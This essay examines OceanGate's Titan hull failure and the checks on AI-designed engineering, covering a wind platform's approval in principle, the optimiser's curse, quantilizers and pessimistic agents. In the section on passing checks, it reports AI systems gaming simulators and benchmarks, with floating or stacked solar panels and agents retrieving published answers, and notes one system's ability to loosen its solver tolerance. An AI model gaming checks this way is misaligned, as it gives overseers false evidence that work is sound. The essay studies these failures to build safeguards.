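OceanGate went ahead with a full-size hull, which reached 4,000 metres without a crew and nearly that depth with one. In 2019, after only 13 dives below 100 metres, the company found a crack in the cylinder. People on board had heard cracking sounds on several dives. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic and lost his job soon afterwards. Further tank tests produced more cracks, and OceanGate scrapped the cylinder.

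For the second hull, OceanGate used carbon-fibre tape that already contained resin. The tape wrinkled in the scale models, and the company identified the wrinkles as the likely cause of the models' failure. Electroimpact, the firm making the new cylinder, insisted on building it in five layers, each about an inch thick, and hardening each one in an oven before adding the next. Electroimpact also agreed to pay the extra cost. To save money, OceanGate never built a model this way and crushed it. OceanGate therefore could not tell from the models in the table how deep the new hull could go.

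### Flaws in the finished hull

Film adhesive joined the five carbon-fibre layers. Some wrinkles formed, and OceanGate staff ground them flat before adding the next layer, but the grinding cut through fibres. After the accident, the NTSB examined pieces that the builders had trimmed from the ends of the cylinder and found pores between the sheets of fibre and gaps up to 0.6 inches long in the adhesive. Its engineers also measured how well the material resisted shearing through the wall, and the strongest sample was about 74% stronger than the weakest.

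The Canadian investigators tested a similar offcut. They calculated a safety factor of 3.05 along the cylinder but only 1.11 around it, where many of the fibres were wavy, and 1.11 is below OceanGate's own target of 1.25. The offcuts may not represent the whole hull, but they are the best evidence of its original strength.

OceanGate could have done the same test before anyone dived in the hull. Its structural analyst had warned that the calculations used theoretical material properties and had recommended measuring the material's actual strength and stiffness. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found no sign in the documents that the company did so.

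### Why the calculated factor meant so little

The load on the Titan was unusually easy to predict. Water pressure at the Titanic is about 40 newtons per square millimetre and depends almost entirely on depth. The average stress squeezing the wall around its circumference is

pressure × diameter / (2 × wall thickness)

which comes to 40 × 1.68 / (2 × 0.127), or about 265 newtons per square millimetre. A designer of a roof or a wing has to guess at the worst snowstorm or gust, but OceanGate could calculate its load to within a few per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty was in the strength of the hull, and for that the company relied on theory.

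A stricter required factor would not have solved this problem. The first design had a calculated factor of 3.4 at the Titanic's depth, more than twice the 1.5 in the American standard, but tests on its models gave only about 1.1. To cover that error, a code would have had to require a calculated factor of more than 3 just for the hull to reach the Titanic with no margin. Engineers could have learned this only by crushing a model, which would also have given them a measured strength to use instead.

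After the second set of models had failed, OceanGate and its analyst calculated a safety factor of 1.83 at 6,000 metres. The company had by then lowered its target to 1.25, so the result encouraged it to consider a thinner, weaker hull to save weight.

The new target matched the number in the ISO standard, but the standard uses that number to set the pressure for a physical test. For the Titan's rated depth of 4,000 metres, the test would have to simulate 5,000 metres. OceanGate's deepest recorded test of the finished hull before it carried passengers simulated about 4,200 metres, because analysts expected the titanium dome to deform around the window at greater depths.

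Even a correct safety factor for one dive would not have shown how many dives the hull could survive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimated how much of the cylinder's fatigue life 24 earlier dives and pressure tests had used up. A perfect cylinder would have used less than 0.00001% of its fatigue life, while one as strong as the weakest sample could have used more than 82%. That is still short of 100%, which suggests that the hull had weaker spots than the samples or suffered some other damage.

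### Listening for damage instead of testing

When the analyst asked about fatigue, OceanGate replied that its monitoring system would detect damage in real time. Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, so the company glued eight acoustic sensors inside the hull and programmed a warning to appear if the sensors picked up too many loud sounds on one dive. Other sensors measured strain, or how much the hull deformed under pressure.

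On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from the Titanic, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain. After looking at the data, Rush told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan went back to the wreck twice that month.

OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB later plotted it against depth. Before the bang, strain rose in a straight line as the submersible descended. On the next three dives, the line from at least one sensor was curved in the first 500 metres. The NTSB concluded that some of the hull's layers had probably separated, or delaminated. Near the surface the separated layers could deform differently, but at greater depth they behaved much like an intact wall. The Canadian investigators saw a similar change but were less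 sure that the bang had caused it, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards.

Delamination makes buckling much easier. A wall's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, so five bonded layers are 5³, or 125, times as stiff as one. The wreckage had separated between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. If both splits had run through the whole cylinder before the implosion, and the resulting walls of one, two and two layers could slide freely, their combined stiffness would have been 1 + 8 + 8, or 17, a loss of 86%. The material would have been about as hard to crush as before. The real loss of stiffness was probably smaller, since the NTSB could not tell how far the second split had spread before the implosion, but it did conclude that part of the wall buckled.

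The acoustic alarm never went off after the bang, because OceanGate had set it using sounds from the first hull and the scale models, which were made differently. Setting it correctly would have required crushing a five-layer hull to record how one sounds as it fails, which was the test OceanGate had skipped.

The sensors also recorded only during dives. The Titan spent part of the following winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 a ship towed it for about 2,900 nautical miles across open sea. The NTSB thinks either the storage or the tow could have added to the damage, but it could not establish what did.

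### OceanGate's case against classification

In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate acknowledged that classification helps ensure that vessels meet accepted standards. But it argued that approval of new designs often takes years because no standards exist for them, and that explaining every innovation to outsiders before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". It added that a classification society inspects a vessel once a year at best and cannot make sure the crew follows safe procedures on each dive.

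Each of these arguments is partly true. No classification society had ready-made rules for a carbon-fibre hull, and a proper test programme would have been slow. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says normal practice for a new hull material is to run hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles on full-scale models. OceanGate's tank tests took about eight to ten hours each. At eight hours each, 1,000 cycles would take 11 months of continuous testing. The argument about operations is also fair, since storage and towing may have contributed to the implosion.

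But the project was slow even without classification. OceanGate began designing a carbon-fibre submersible in 2013, discussed classification with the Norway-based society DNV from 2016 and gave up on it in 2018. It first reached the Titanic in 2021, after scrapping one hull and missing two summers of planned expeditions. A multi-year approval could have run alongside much of that work. Cost also mattered, and according to an industry colleague, Rush called classification "too expensive".

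A smaller test programme could also have supported a more modest claim. The Titan went through 24 significant dives and pressure tests before it failed. US military designers applied a factor of 4 to an aircraft's flying time. With the same factor, OceanGate would have needed to test a second hull for about 100 cycles, or roughly five weeks in a tank. The test might have missed damage from freezing or towing, but it would have given the company some evidence about fatigue, which it otherwise lacked.

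Other builders have had unusual submersibles approved. By 2024, one had made an acrylic sphere for depths of 4,000 metres that met a classification society's requirements. In 2018, the Marine Technology Society's submersibles committee recommended a similar route to Rush, with a prototype test programme witnessed by a classification society.

### How regulators approve something new

DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-A203 sets out a formal procedure for technology that existing standards do not cover. Engineers first rate how well proven each part is and how familiar its intended use is. A proven part in a familiar use goes into category 1, where ordinary standards are enough, and an unproven part in a new use goes into category 4, the most demanding. For every part above category 1, the engineers list the ways it could fail, rank them by likelihood and consequence, and plan analyses or tests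 to deal with each.

Under this procedure, the Titan's titanium domes would probably have needed fairly little new evidence, but its carbon-fibre cylinder would have needed a great deal. Carbon fibre was well proven in aircraft, but not in a thick-walled, crewed hull under repeated crushing pressure.

Aviation regulators do something similar through special conditions. When the normal rules do not adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration writes extra requirements meant to provide the same level of safety. It did this in 2007 for the Boeing 787, whose fuselage is mostly carbon fibre. Existing rules were based on the assumption that a metal fuselage would crumple and absorb energy in a crash. Boeing had to show that passengers in the 787 would be about as likely to survive an impact at up to 30 feet per second as those in earlier wide-body airliners.

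In both systems, a design that departs from the code loses the code's exemption from testing, at least for the parts that are new. Engineers still have to think of the ways a new design could fail, and Tacoma Narrows showed that they can miss one. But a realistic test can reveal a failure mode they did not anticipate. OceanGate's models, for example, failed in testing because of wrinkles that the calculations had left out.

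### Changes to the rules since the accident

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced 17 safety recommendations. According to the shipping news site PortNews, investigators concluded that the accident was preventable and blamed it mainly on OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection.

In October 2025, the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard commission an expert study and then write binding US rules for crewed submersibles. It also wanted the Coast Guard to propose making the 2001 guidelines for passenger submersibles from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, mandatory worldwide. Under those guidelines, the hull's materials, permitted stresses and tests should satisfy a classification society.

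Canada's transport department issued a bulletin in April 2026 that set out its requirements for passenger submersibles, but bulletins are not enforceable. In June the Transportation Safety Board of Canada therefore recommended that Canada make the IMO guidelines compulsory for every crewed submersible that is registered there, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship, as the Titan did.

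Stricter rules would also need enforcement. According to the Coast Guard, US law already required an inspection of the Titan because it carried paying passengers. OceanGate called them "mission specialists", never registered the submersible in any country and did not arrange an inspection. Canadian officials knew the Titan was operating from St. John's between 2021 and 2023, but they were unsure whether their shipping law applied to it and never inspected it.

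## An AI-designed wind platform that passed a code review

No code covered the Titan's hull, but codes for floating steel structures are well established. Engineers can give these codes to an AI system as limits on its designs. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) describes using this approach to design the floating base of a 20-megawatt (MW) offshore wind turbine. Language models directed the work, and conventional engineering programs did the calculations. The China Classification Society (CCS) then gave the design approval in principle, an early-stage endorsement.

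The team compared the result with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration platform that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years:

| | AI design | TuQiang |
|---|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt (tonnes) | 255.5 | 278 |
| Total steel (tonnes) | 5,110 | 5,560 |
| Cost per kilowatt (yuan) | 18,197 | 19,800 |

The AI design needs 8.1% less steel than the human design and costs 8.1% less. TuQiang's chief scientist and chief engineer co-wrote the paper, so the team had good data on the human design but also knew the figures it had to beat.

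### How the system produced the design

A language model first turned the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the classification rules into a structured specification. The system then took the new platform's basic layout and dimensions from an existing one. The paper's example is OC4, a published research design for a 5 MW turbine.

Next, the system looked for a better arrangement of the steel. A program divided the available space into small elements and calculated how much load each one carried. It removed elements that carried little and put material back where stress was high, until the layout was very stiff for a fixed amount of material.

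The system then enlarged this layout for the bigger turbine. It kept the vertical dimensions and multiplied the horizontal ones by

s = x√(P_target / P_base)

where P_base and P_target are the power of the old and new turbines. Going from 5 MW to 20 MW gives a square root of 2, so the columns become roughly twice as wide and stand twice as far apart. The system adjusted the correction x to save steel while keeping the platform's tilt within 5 degrees at the turbine's maximum rated thrust.

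To set the diameter and wall thickness of each tube, the system used particle swarm optimisation. This method starts with a group of candidate designs and repeatedly moves each one towards the best designs found so far. Over up to 100 rounds, it looked for the lightest platform that met these limits:

- in operation, the platform tilts by no more than 5 degrees on average and 10 degrees at most
- no unity check for strength exceeds 1.0
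- the structure's natural frequency stays away from the rotor's turning rate and from the rate at which its blades pass the tower
- fatigue damage at the critical welds stays within the permitted amount

Quick calculations guided this search, and a more detailed program called Zwind then simulated the wind, the waves, the turbine's controls and the flexing structure together, in normal operation and in an extreme sea state. The limit states covered strength, serviceability, fatigue and accidental damage. When a calculation crashed or a result broke a limit, the system chose from a fixed set of corrections and tried again.

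For fatigue, the design had to meet a safety factor of 3 on its 25-year life, so its welds needed a calculated life of at least 75 years. This reserve is smaller than it sounds, because the fatigue life of a welded joint falls roughly with the cube of the stress. If the real stress were 1.44 times the calculated stress, the welds would last only 25 years.

The AI design therefore had the margins that the rules required. But a program that minimises weight tends to remove any capacity beyond those margins, whereas the designers of British steel buildings seemed reluctant to go above a utilisation of 0.8. If TuQiang's engineers stopped at an average utilisation of 0.92 and the program went to 1.0, that difference alone could explain a saving of 8%. The steel totals do not show how much of the saving came from a better shape rather than a smaller reserve.

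### What approval in principle covers

A classification society gives approval in principle to a concept or preliminary design that appears feasible and meets the relevant rules. Yu and colleagues submitted drawings, along with calculations of the platform's strength, fatigue life, moorings, motion in waves and stability, including its stability when damaged.

CCS's experts sent three rounds of questions, first about the basis of the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team answered with extra analyses and revised the design before CCS issued the certificate. The system had logged every calculation, so the team could trace each question to the step that produced the disputed figure.

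This is meaningful evidence because specialists outside the team examined the design and asked for more than the system had produced. It also helped that the platform is a steel semi-submersible, a familiar type with wide columns that float partly under water. But TuQiang was the first floating wind platform of 20 MW, so there is no long service record at this size. The beams that cracked at Northridge were also larger than those covered by the evidence behind their code.

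Approval in principle does not permit anyone to build the platform. People still have to do the detailed design, and CCS would have to review it. The AI system produces no weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting parts in the shipyard, and it only approximates the limits of what a yard can build. Detailed design could also add steel. If TuQiang's figure already includes such additions, part of the 8.1% saving will disappear.

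Zwind also leaves out some of the sea's most violent effects, so a unity check below 1.0 is little evidence that the platform would withstand them. Yu and colleagues say that engineers would need wave-basin tests or extremely compute-intensive fluid simulations to study breaking waves, water slamming against the hull, and some failures that can occur when wind and waves come from different directions.

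### An automated reviewer that rewards using less steel

A classification society cannot review thousands of candidates, so the system scores them itself. Its "Automated Reviewer" gives each design up to 100 points in five categories and combines them with these weights:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 30% |
| Cost | 25% |
| Capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

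The search can stop when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 in every category. CCS approved a design that scored 91, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the threshold is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

One approval is very weak support for that conclusion, and the team revised the design during the review. Even without revisions, one pass in one attempt would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. The team also submitted only its highest-scoring candidate, so we can't infer from the approval how CCS would judge a design that scored 85 or 60.

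The other evidence comes from 11 earlier floating wind projects. The team scored them with the Automated Reviewer and then with published classification rules, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.717, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only 11 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The team had also calibrated the reviewer on the same projects, and it based the second set of scores on its own reading of the rules, not on regulators' decisions. The paper also reports that the two scores agreed closely for 89% of projects, which is possible with eight out of nine projects but not with any whole number out of 11.

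A more basic problem is that the threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile of scores among projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects would fall below it. It separates the most competitive approved designs from other approved designs. To find out whether the reviewer can predict a rejection, the team would need designs that regulators had rejected.

Steel and cost together make up 55% of the score, so the reviewer penalises most ways of adding a margin. If the team had thickened the walls of the winning design and lost 11 points in each of those two categories, its total would have dropped from 91 to just under 85, and the system would have kept searching. A longer fatigue life could win back some points, but extra strength could not, because strength is not one of the five categories and is covered only by separate pass-or-fail checks.

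The reviewer also runs no structural simulations. It takes its figures from the earlier steps, so it would not detect an error in them. It is a reasonable way to rank designs by competitiveness once they have passed the physical checks, but it adds little evidence that they are safe.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best of many calculated designs tends to select one whose performance has been overestimated. Suppose 1,000 platforms are equally strong, and a computer model estimates the strength of each with a random error of 5%. The platform with the highest estimate will usually be weaker than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

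Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out their proof, which doesn't assume a particular error curve. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, but its true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

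When the options are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the average overestimate depends only on the size of the error and the number of options:

| Designs compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | With a 5% model error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16% |

The overestimate starts to reduce the code's margin when the designer removes material from the winning platform. Suppose the code requires a factor of 1.5 and the platform's calculated strength is 16% above the requirement, but the whole surplus is an overestimate. A program that minimises weight will thin the walls until the unity check reaches 1.0, which lowers the real factor to 1.5 divided by 1.16, or 1.29. If the designer uses the search only to choose a shape and leaves the walls thick, the real factor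 stays at 1.5.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because then only the estimation errors determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. It falls to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

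A search through options that really differ also finds better designs. Suppose the candidates' true strengths vary by 5%, as much as the model's errors. The candidate the model rates highest out of 1,000 will appear about 23% stronger than average but will really be about 11% stronger, so the designer can safely trim only half of the apparent extra strength.

Errors shared by all the candidates do not add to the winner's curse. If Zwind understates every wave load by 5%, the ranking stays the same and the winner is no more overrated than the others. Candidates that are variants of one platform probably share most of their errors. If three-quarters of the variance in a 5% error is shared, the best of 1,000 is overstated by about 8% instead of 16%. A search across very different shapes benefits less from shared errors, because the model may be wrong about each shape in a different way. As with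 optimised rocket shells, the winner may also be unusually sensitive to small flaws.

Human designers also choose among options. If a typical team compares ten, its winner is already overstated by about 8% under the same assumptions, and the safety record behind the codes includes designs chosen that way. Moving from ten candidates to 1,000 adds roughly another 8%, and the system Yu and colleagues describe can explore thousands. They also recommend repeating the whole process several times, because a language model can make different choices on each run. That is a good test of consistency, but submitting only the best result of all the runs would increase the overstatement.

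Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what the designer expected beforehand, with less reliable estimates moved further. In the example where true strengths and errors both vary by 5%, this would halve the winner's apparent advantage, which is the right correction. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where to get the probabilities. For a new kind of structure, engineers may have little idea how large the model's errors are.

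A fresh estimate of the winner is often more practical, because the search has not selected for its errors. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes such a check on a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. An AI agent changed about 1,650 values in the computer drawing and reduced the calculated strain by a third. The researchers simulated a design from earlier pilot sessions in a separate, more detailed model that the agent had never used, and found 14% less strain than in the original. The two figures describe different designs, so they do not show how much the first model overestimated the improvement, but the pilot design's improvement was not just a fault in the agent's own simulator.

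### How little extra margin would cancel the saving

A regulator could ask for a larger safety factor to cover this kind of error. If a platform's steel grows in proportion to its required strength, an extra factor of about 1.09 (278 divided by 255.5) would cancel the AI design's entire saving. A factor of 1.16, enough to cover the worst case for 1,000 candidates, would raise the steel to about 297 tonnes per megawatt, which is more than TuQiang uses and just below the Chinese government's target of 300.

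The real penalty would probably be smaller. Under the cube-root rule for flat plates that fail by buckling, an extra factor of about 1.29 would cancel the saving. Where the tilt limit sets a column's width, a higher strength factor might add no steel. Still, an 8% saving is small compared with the uncertainty in the loads and strengths of an untested structure.

### Passing the checks without meeting the need

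The optimiser's curse assumes random errors. A search can also find and exploit a specific fault in a simulator, and then the overestimate has no natural limit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, including several that exploited gaps in their instructions or simulators.

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) asked an AI system at Google to arrange solar panels in three dimensions to collect as much energy as possible in a day. Its first designs appeared to be about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of the panels hung unsupported in mid-air. The simulator calculated only light, so the missing supports did not count against the design.

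The researchers added a check that every panel was connected to the ground. No safety factor on the energy estimate would have made the floating panels buildable. The search then produced slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked so closely that the simulator did not register their shadows and counted the same sunlight for several panels. After the team fixed this too, the best designs collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. With the same panel area as an earlier human design, the gain was only 2.9%.

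In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looked for such faults in advance. While building a set of tasks in which AI agents design instruments that guide neutron beams, they found nine ways to score points without designing anything. For example, a simple rule could copy the answer from numbers in the instructions. In a pilot audit, agents in four of seven runs used permitted tools to retrieve the published design they were supposed to reproduce.

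One of Ding and Do's safeguards uses a conservation law to limit how many neutrons an instrument can deliver through a given area, range of angles and range of wavelengths. In two types of task, a design that exceeds this limit by more than 10% fails, whatever the simulator reports. A check like this can catch exploits nobody anticipated, as long as they produce impossible results.

Designs can also fail without exploiting a fault, simply because the search did not include every requirement. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, built an AI system that revises a building until a structural simulation shows that it meets the code's limits. They then applied checks that the system had not used during the search. With one language model, the results for 390 designs on the harder tasks were:

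| Check | Share of designs that passed |
|---|---|
| Code limits used during the search | 91% |
| Separate wind simulation | 70% |
| Separate earthquake simulation | 61% |
| Rule on beam proportions | 46% |
| All of these | 36% |

The rule on beam proportions requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. The search often met the strength limits by thickening columns, which shortened the clear span between them. When the researchers built this rule into the search, the share of designs passing every check rose from 36% to 45%, and the designs used about 10% less concrete. The separate wind and earthquake checks relied on the same physical model as the search, so they could not reveal errors in that model.

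Jiang and colleagues also replaced the simulation with a language model that judged designs from their written parameters. Of the designs it accepted, 58% did not meet the code, and a more capable model did hardly any better, at 57%. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns of a related problem in software, where an agent that can run its checker during development may pass without building what the user asked for.

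Fixed programs calculated the wind platform's strength, the system could use only approved tools, and CCS reviewed the result. These safeguards gave better protection than a language model's opinion. Yu and colleagues report no sign that the system exploited a fault. But when a calculation did not settle on an answer, one permitted correction was to relax the solver's tolerance, which means accepting a less exact result. Engineers do this too, but when a system can loosen its own checks, someone needs to check when it did so, and the logs make that possible.

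*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a stricter way to handle uncertain calculations. A computer drawing program written by AI produced part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and the part passed all 23 geometry checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same if the analyst divided the part into smaller elements. Before the run, Tan had made this evidence a requirement, so the stress criteria did not pass automatically and went to an engineer for judgement.

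### AI-designed hardware on the test stand

Small products are much easier to check than a 5,000-tonne platform. Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt to Prototype*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 design a satellite-navigation antenna and its amplifier on one circuit board. The design took about two hours and met every specification in simulation, but the team was still waiting to build and measure it at the time of the paper. Human reviewers had already found places where the simulated circuit differed from the layout. In one, Claude had simulated a T-shaped joint as a crossing.

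Rocket engines provide the best examples of physical tests. The Dubai company LEAP 71 designs them with Noyron, software that uses built-in physics and engineering knowledge to turn performance requirements into a 3D-printable shape. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a notice from the test site's operator, confirms a long burn of a kerosene engine with 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. A later engine with the same thrust was an aerospike, in which the exhaust expands around a central spike instead of inside a bell-shaped nozzle. It fired successfully on the first attempt, according to Fraunhofer ILT, the German research institute that heat-treated it.

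LEAP 71 then fired two 20-kilonewton methane engines, one with a bell nozzle and one an aerospike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, without direct human design input. The company was more careful about what the tests had proved, telling Davies, of the trade publication TCT Magazine, that Noyron could now produce kerosene engines that work first time and was "close to" doing the same for methane.

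These firings are better evidence than any calculated margin, because heat, pressure and vibration acted on the real metal. But most of the accounts come from companies and institutes that took part, which have less reason to publicise failures than successes. A few successful firings also do not show how many times an engine can be used. The evidence is further limited by engine size. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026), a company that plans to use Noyron's engines, announced that a manufacturer had printed one with ten times the thrust, 200 kilonewtons, but its first firing was still to come.

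The wind platform's designers cannot learn from a failure and build another, as a company can when it prints and fires an engine within three weeks. Yu and colleagues say that any claim that the platform would survive a typhoon needs the same full-scale sea trial planned for TuQiang.

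## Rules that would keep an AI designer conservative, and their price

Some AI-made designs will go into use before anyone can run a full-scale trial. For extra protection, a regulator could require a larger safety factor on the finished design, keep the AI within the range of designs that have already worked, or limit how hard it searches for the best score. Each rule protects against different failures.

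### What each requirement could catch

A larger safety factor covers moderate errors in the failure modes that designers have calculated, but it protects against one they left out, such as the flutter at Tacoma Narrows, only by luck. It also leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged, so the AI can still choose the design that its simulator overrates most. The larger factor requires extra material, which could easily cancel a saving as small as the AI-designed wind platform's 8.1%.

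Keeping to proven designs can protect against failure modes that nobody has listed. If a hundred platforms of similar size, shape and material have stood in similar seas for decades, a serious weakness common to all of them would probably have caused some failures by now. But an AI that keeps each of 50 dimensions within its past range can still combine them in a way that nobody has tried. Tacoma Narrows was new in this way, because it combined a light deck with a long span. A strict rule requiring proven designs would also exclude good new ones, such as the George Washington Bridge.

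A rule could limit the AI's search by capping the number of candidates, stopping at a design that is good enough, or making the AI choose at random among several good designs. Such limits help with failures that become more likely as the score rises, whether or not anyone has listed them. Examples include the optimiser's curse, simulator faults that a search exploits, and rocket shells so finely tuned that small dents ruin them. The limits do not help with a weakness that all the candidates share. Limiting the search also means missing any better performance the AI would have found by searching harder.

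### Choosing at random among the best trusted designs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a precise limit on search that she called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, a quantilizer takes options from a trusted source, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the best fraction q instead of taking the top one. For engineering, the trusted source could be a design team with a good safety record.

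Suppose the team produces design x with probability p(x), and the design would cause harm h(x), which is zero or more. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q. The probabilities of the remaining designs add up to q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ h(x) p(x)/q, over the best designs ≤ (1/q) Σ h(x) p(x), over all designs

The inequality holds because harm is never negative, so adding the discarded designs back in cannot lower the sum. The sum on the right is the team's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the team's.

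This proof does not assume that the score is accurate or that anyone knows how the designs might fail. The bound therefore covers failure modes whether or not anyone has listed them, which a safety factor is not guaranteed to do.

If the team's designs fail once in 100,000 and performance follows a normal curve, the results for different values of q are:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average gain in performance, in standard deviations | Highest possible failure rate |
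|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

Lowering q from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.7 standard deviations of performance but raises the risk bound tenfold. The failure rate reaches the bound only if every design that would fail scores in the top q. If failure is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000 for every q.

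An engineer could get almost the same result by drawing 100 designs from the team and keeping the best. The chance that at least one of the 100 would fail is at most 100 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000, and the average gain is 2.51 standard deviations.

No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. If a method chose some design more than 1/q times as often as the team does, and that design turned out to be the only harmful one, the method's expected harm would exceed the bound. So no design can have a probability above p(x)/q, and the average score is highest when the highest-scoring designs each get that maximum.

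The loss in performance may be modest. Suppose the steel needed by the team's designs varies by 5% around its average. A quantilizer that kept the best 13% would save about 8.1% on average, as much as the wind platform did, with a failure rate no more than eight times the team's. Keeping the best 1% would save about 13%. Errors in the scores would reduce these savings.

The best value of q depends on how bad a failure would be. If one failure is as bad as losing 1,000 standard deviations of performance, and the failure rate is at its bound, the best q is about 2.5%. If a failure is 100 times worse than that, a quantilizer offers almost no advantage over using the team's designs unranked.

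### What the bound takes for granted

A quantilizer never picks a design that its trusted source could not produce, because p(x) is zero for that design. If an engineer adds such a design from elsewhere, the bound does not apply to it. *when to use quantilization* notes that any method that can choose an option outside the trusted source can have unlimited losses. A quantilizer therefore could not have justified the Titan's carbon-fibre hull, since there was no fleet of proven hulls like it to draw from. Such a design needs the tests and analysis of a technology qualification procedure.

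An apparently easier rule is to lower the scores of unusual designs and then take the best one. This always selects one particular design, however rarely the trusted source would have produced it. If the penalty is too small to outweigh an error in the score, that design can be one that fails every time.

The bound also depends on a failure rate that is hard to measure. If 1,000 proven designs have never failed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. With q at 1%, the bound would be 30%, which is useless for a building or an aircraft. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 different failure-free designs. Making more copies of one design does not help much, because the calculation depends on how often the team produces a bad design.

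Dividing a project into parts can also weaken the bound. Suppose an AI picks a platform's hull from the best 1% of trusted hulls and separately picks its moorings from the best 1% of trusted moorings. A dangerous combination of the two could then be 10,000 (100 × 100) times as likely as before. With an original failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that raises the bound to 1 in 10. The AI can avoid this by ranking complete platforms and keeping the best 1%. But engineers normally design large structures in parts, and unexpected failures often arise from interactions between the parts.

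### An agent that assumes the worst

A pessimistic agent deals with unknown dangers by assuming that unfamiliar actions may turn out badly. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mathematically define such an agent as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring it a high numerical reward.

The agent starts with a degree of belief in each of many theories about how the world works, and updates those beliefs as evidence comes in. At each step it collects the most probable theories until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those theories is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

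Suppose a familiar platform earns a reward of 6 under every theory. A novel platform earns 10 under a theory the agent gives 90% probability, but collapses and earns 0 under another the agent gives 8%. If β is 80%, the agent considers only the first theory and builds the novel platform. If β is 95%, it must also consider the second theory, so it builds the familiar platform.

A purely pessimistic agent might never learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action. It does this more often when the mentor might earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case, and always when every option has a worst case of zero.

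Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

The proof of this last result does not require anyone to describe the danger. For an event such as a collapse by some unknown mechanism, the agent's collection of theories includes one that agrees with the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event has never happened, the evidence fits this theory as well as it fits the truth. If β is high enough, the theory stays among those the agent considers, so the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor.

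The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is its initial belief in the theory that predicts zero reward. If w is 1 in 100,000, keeping that chance below 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. The agent must then take extremely unlikely theories seriously, and at least one of them will predict a bad result for almost any new action. The same reasoning applies to harmless things that haven't been done before, such as building the first platform with an unusual number of columns, so the agent would tend to leave innovation to its mentor.

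Still, a pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Both actions are familiar, so it can improve on the mentor without trying anything new.

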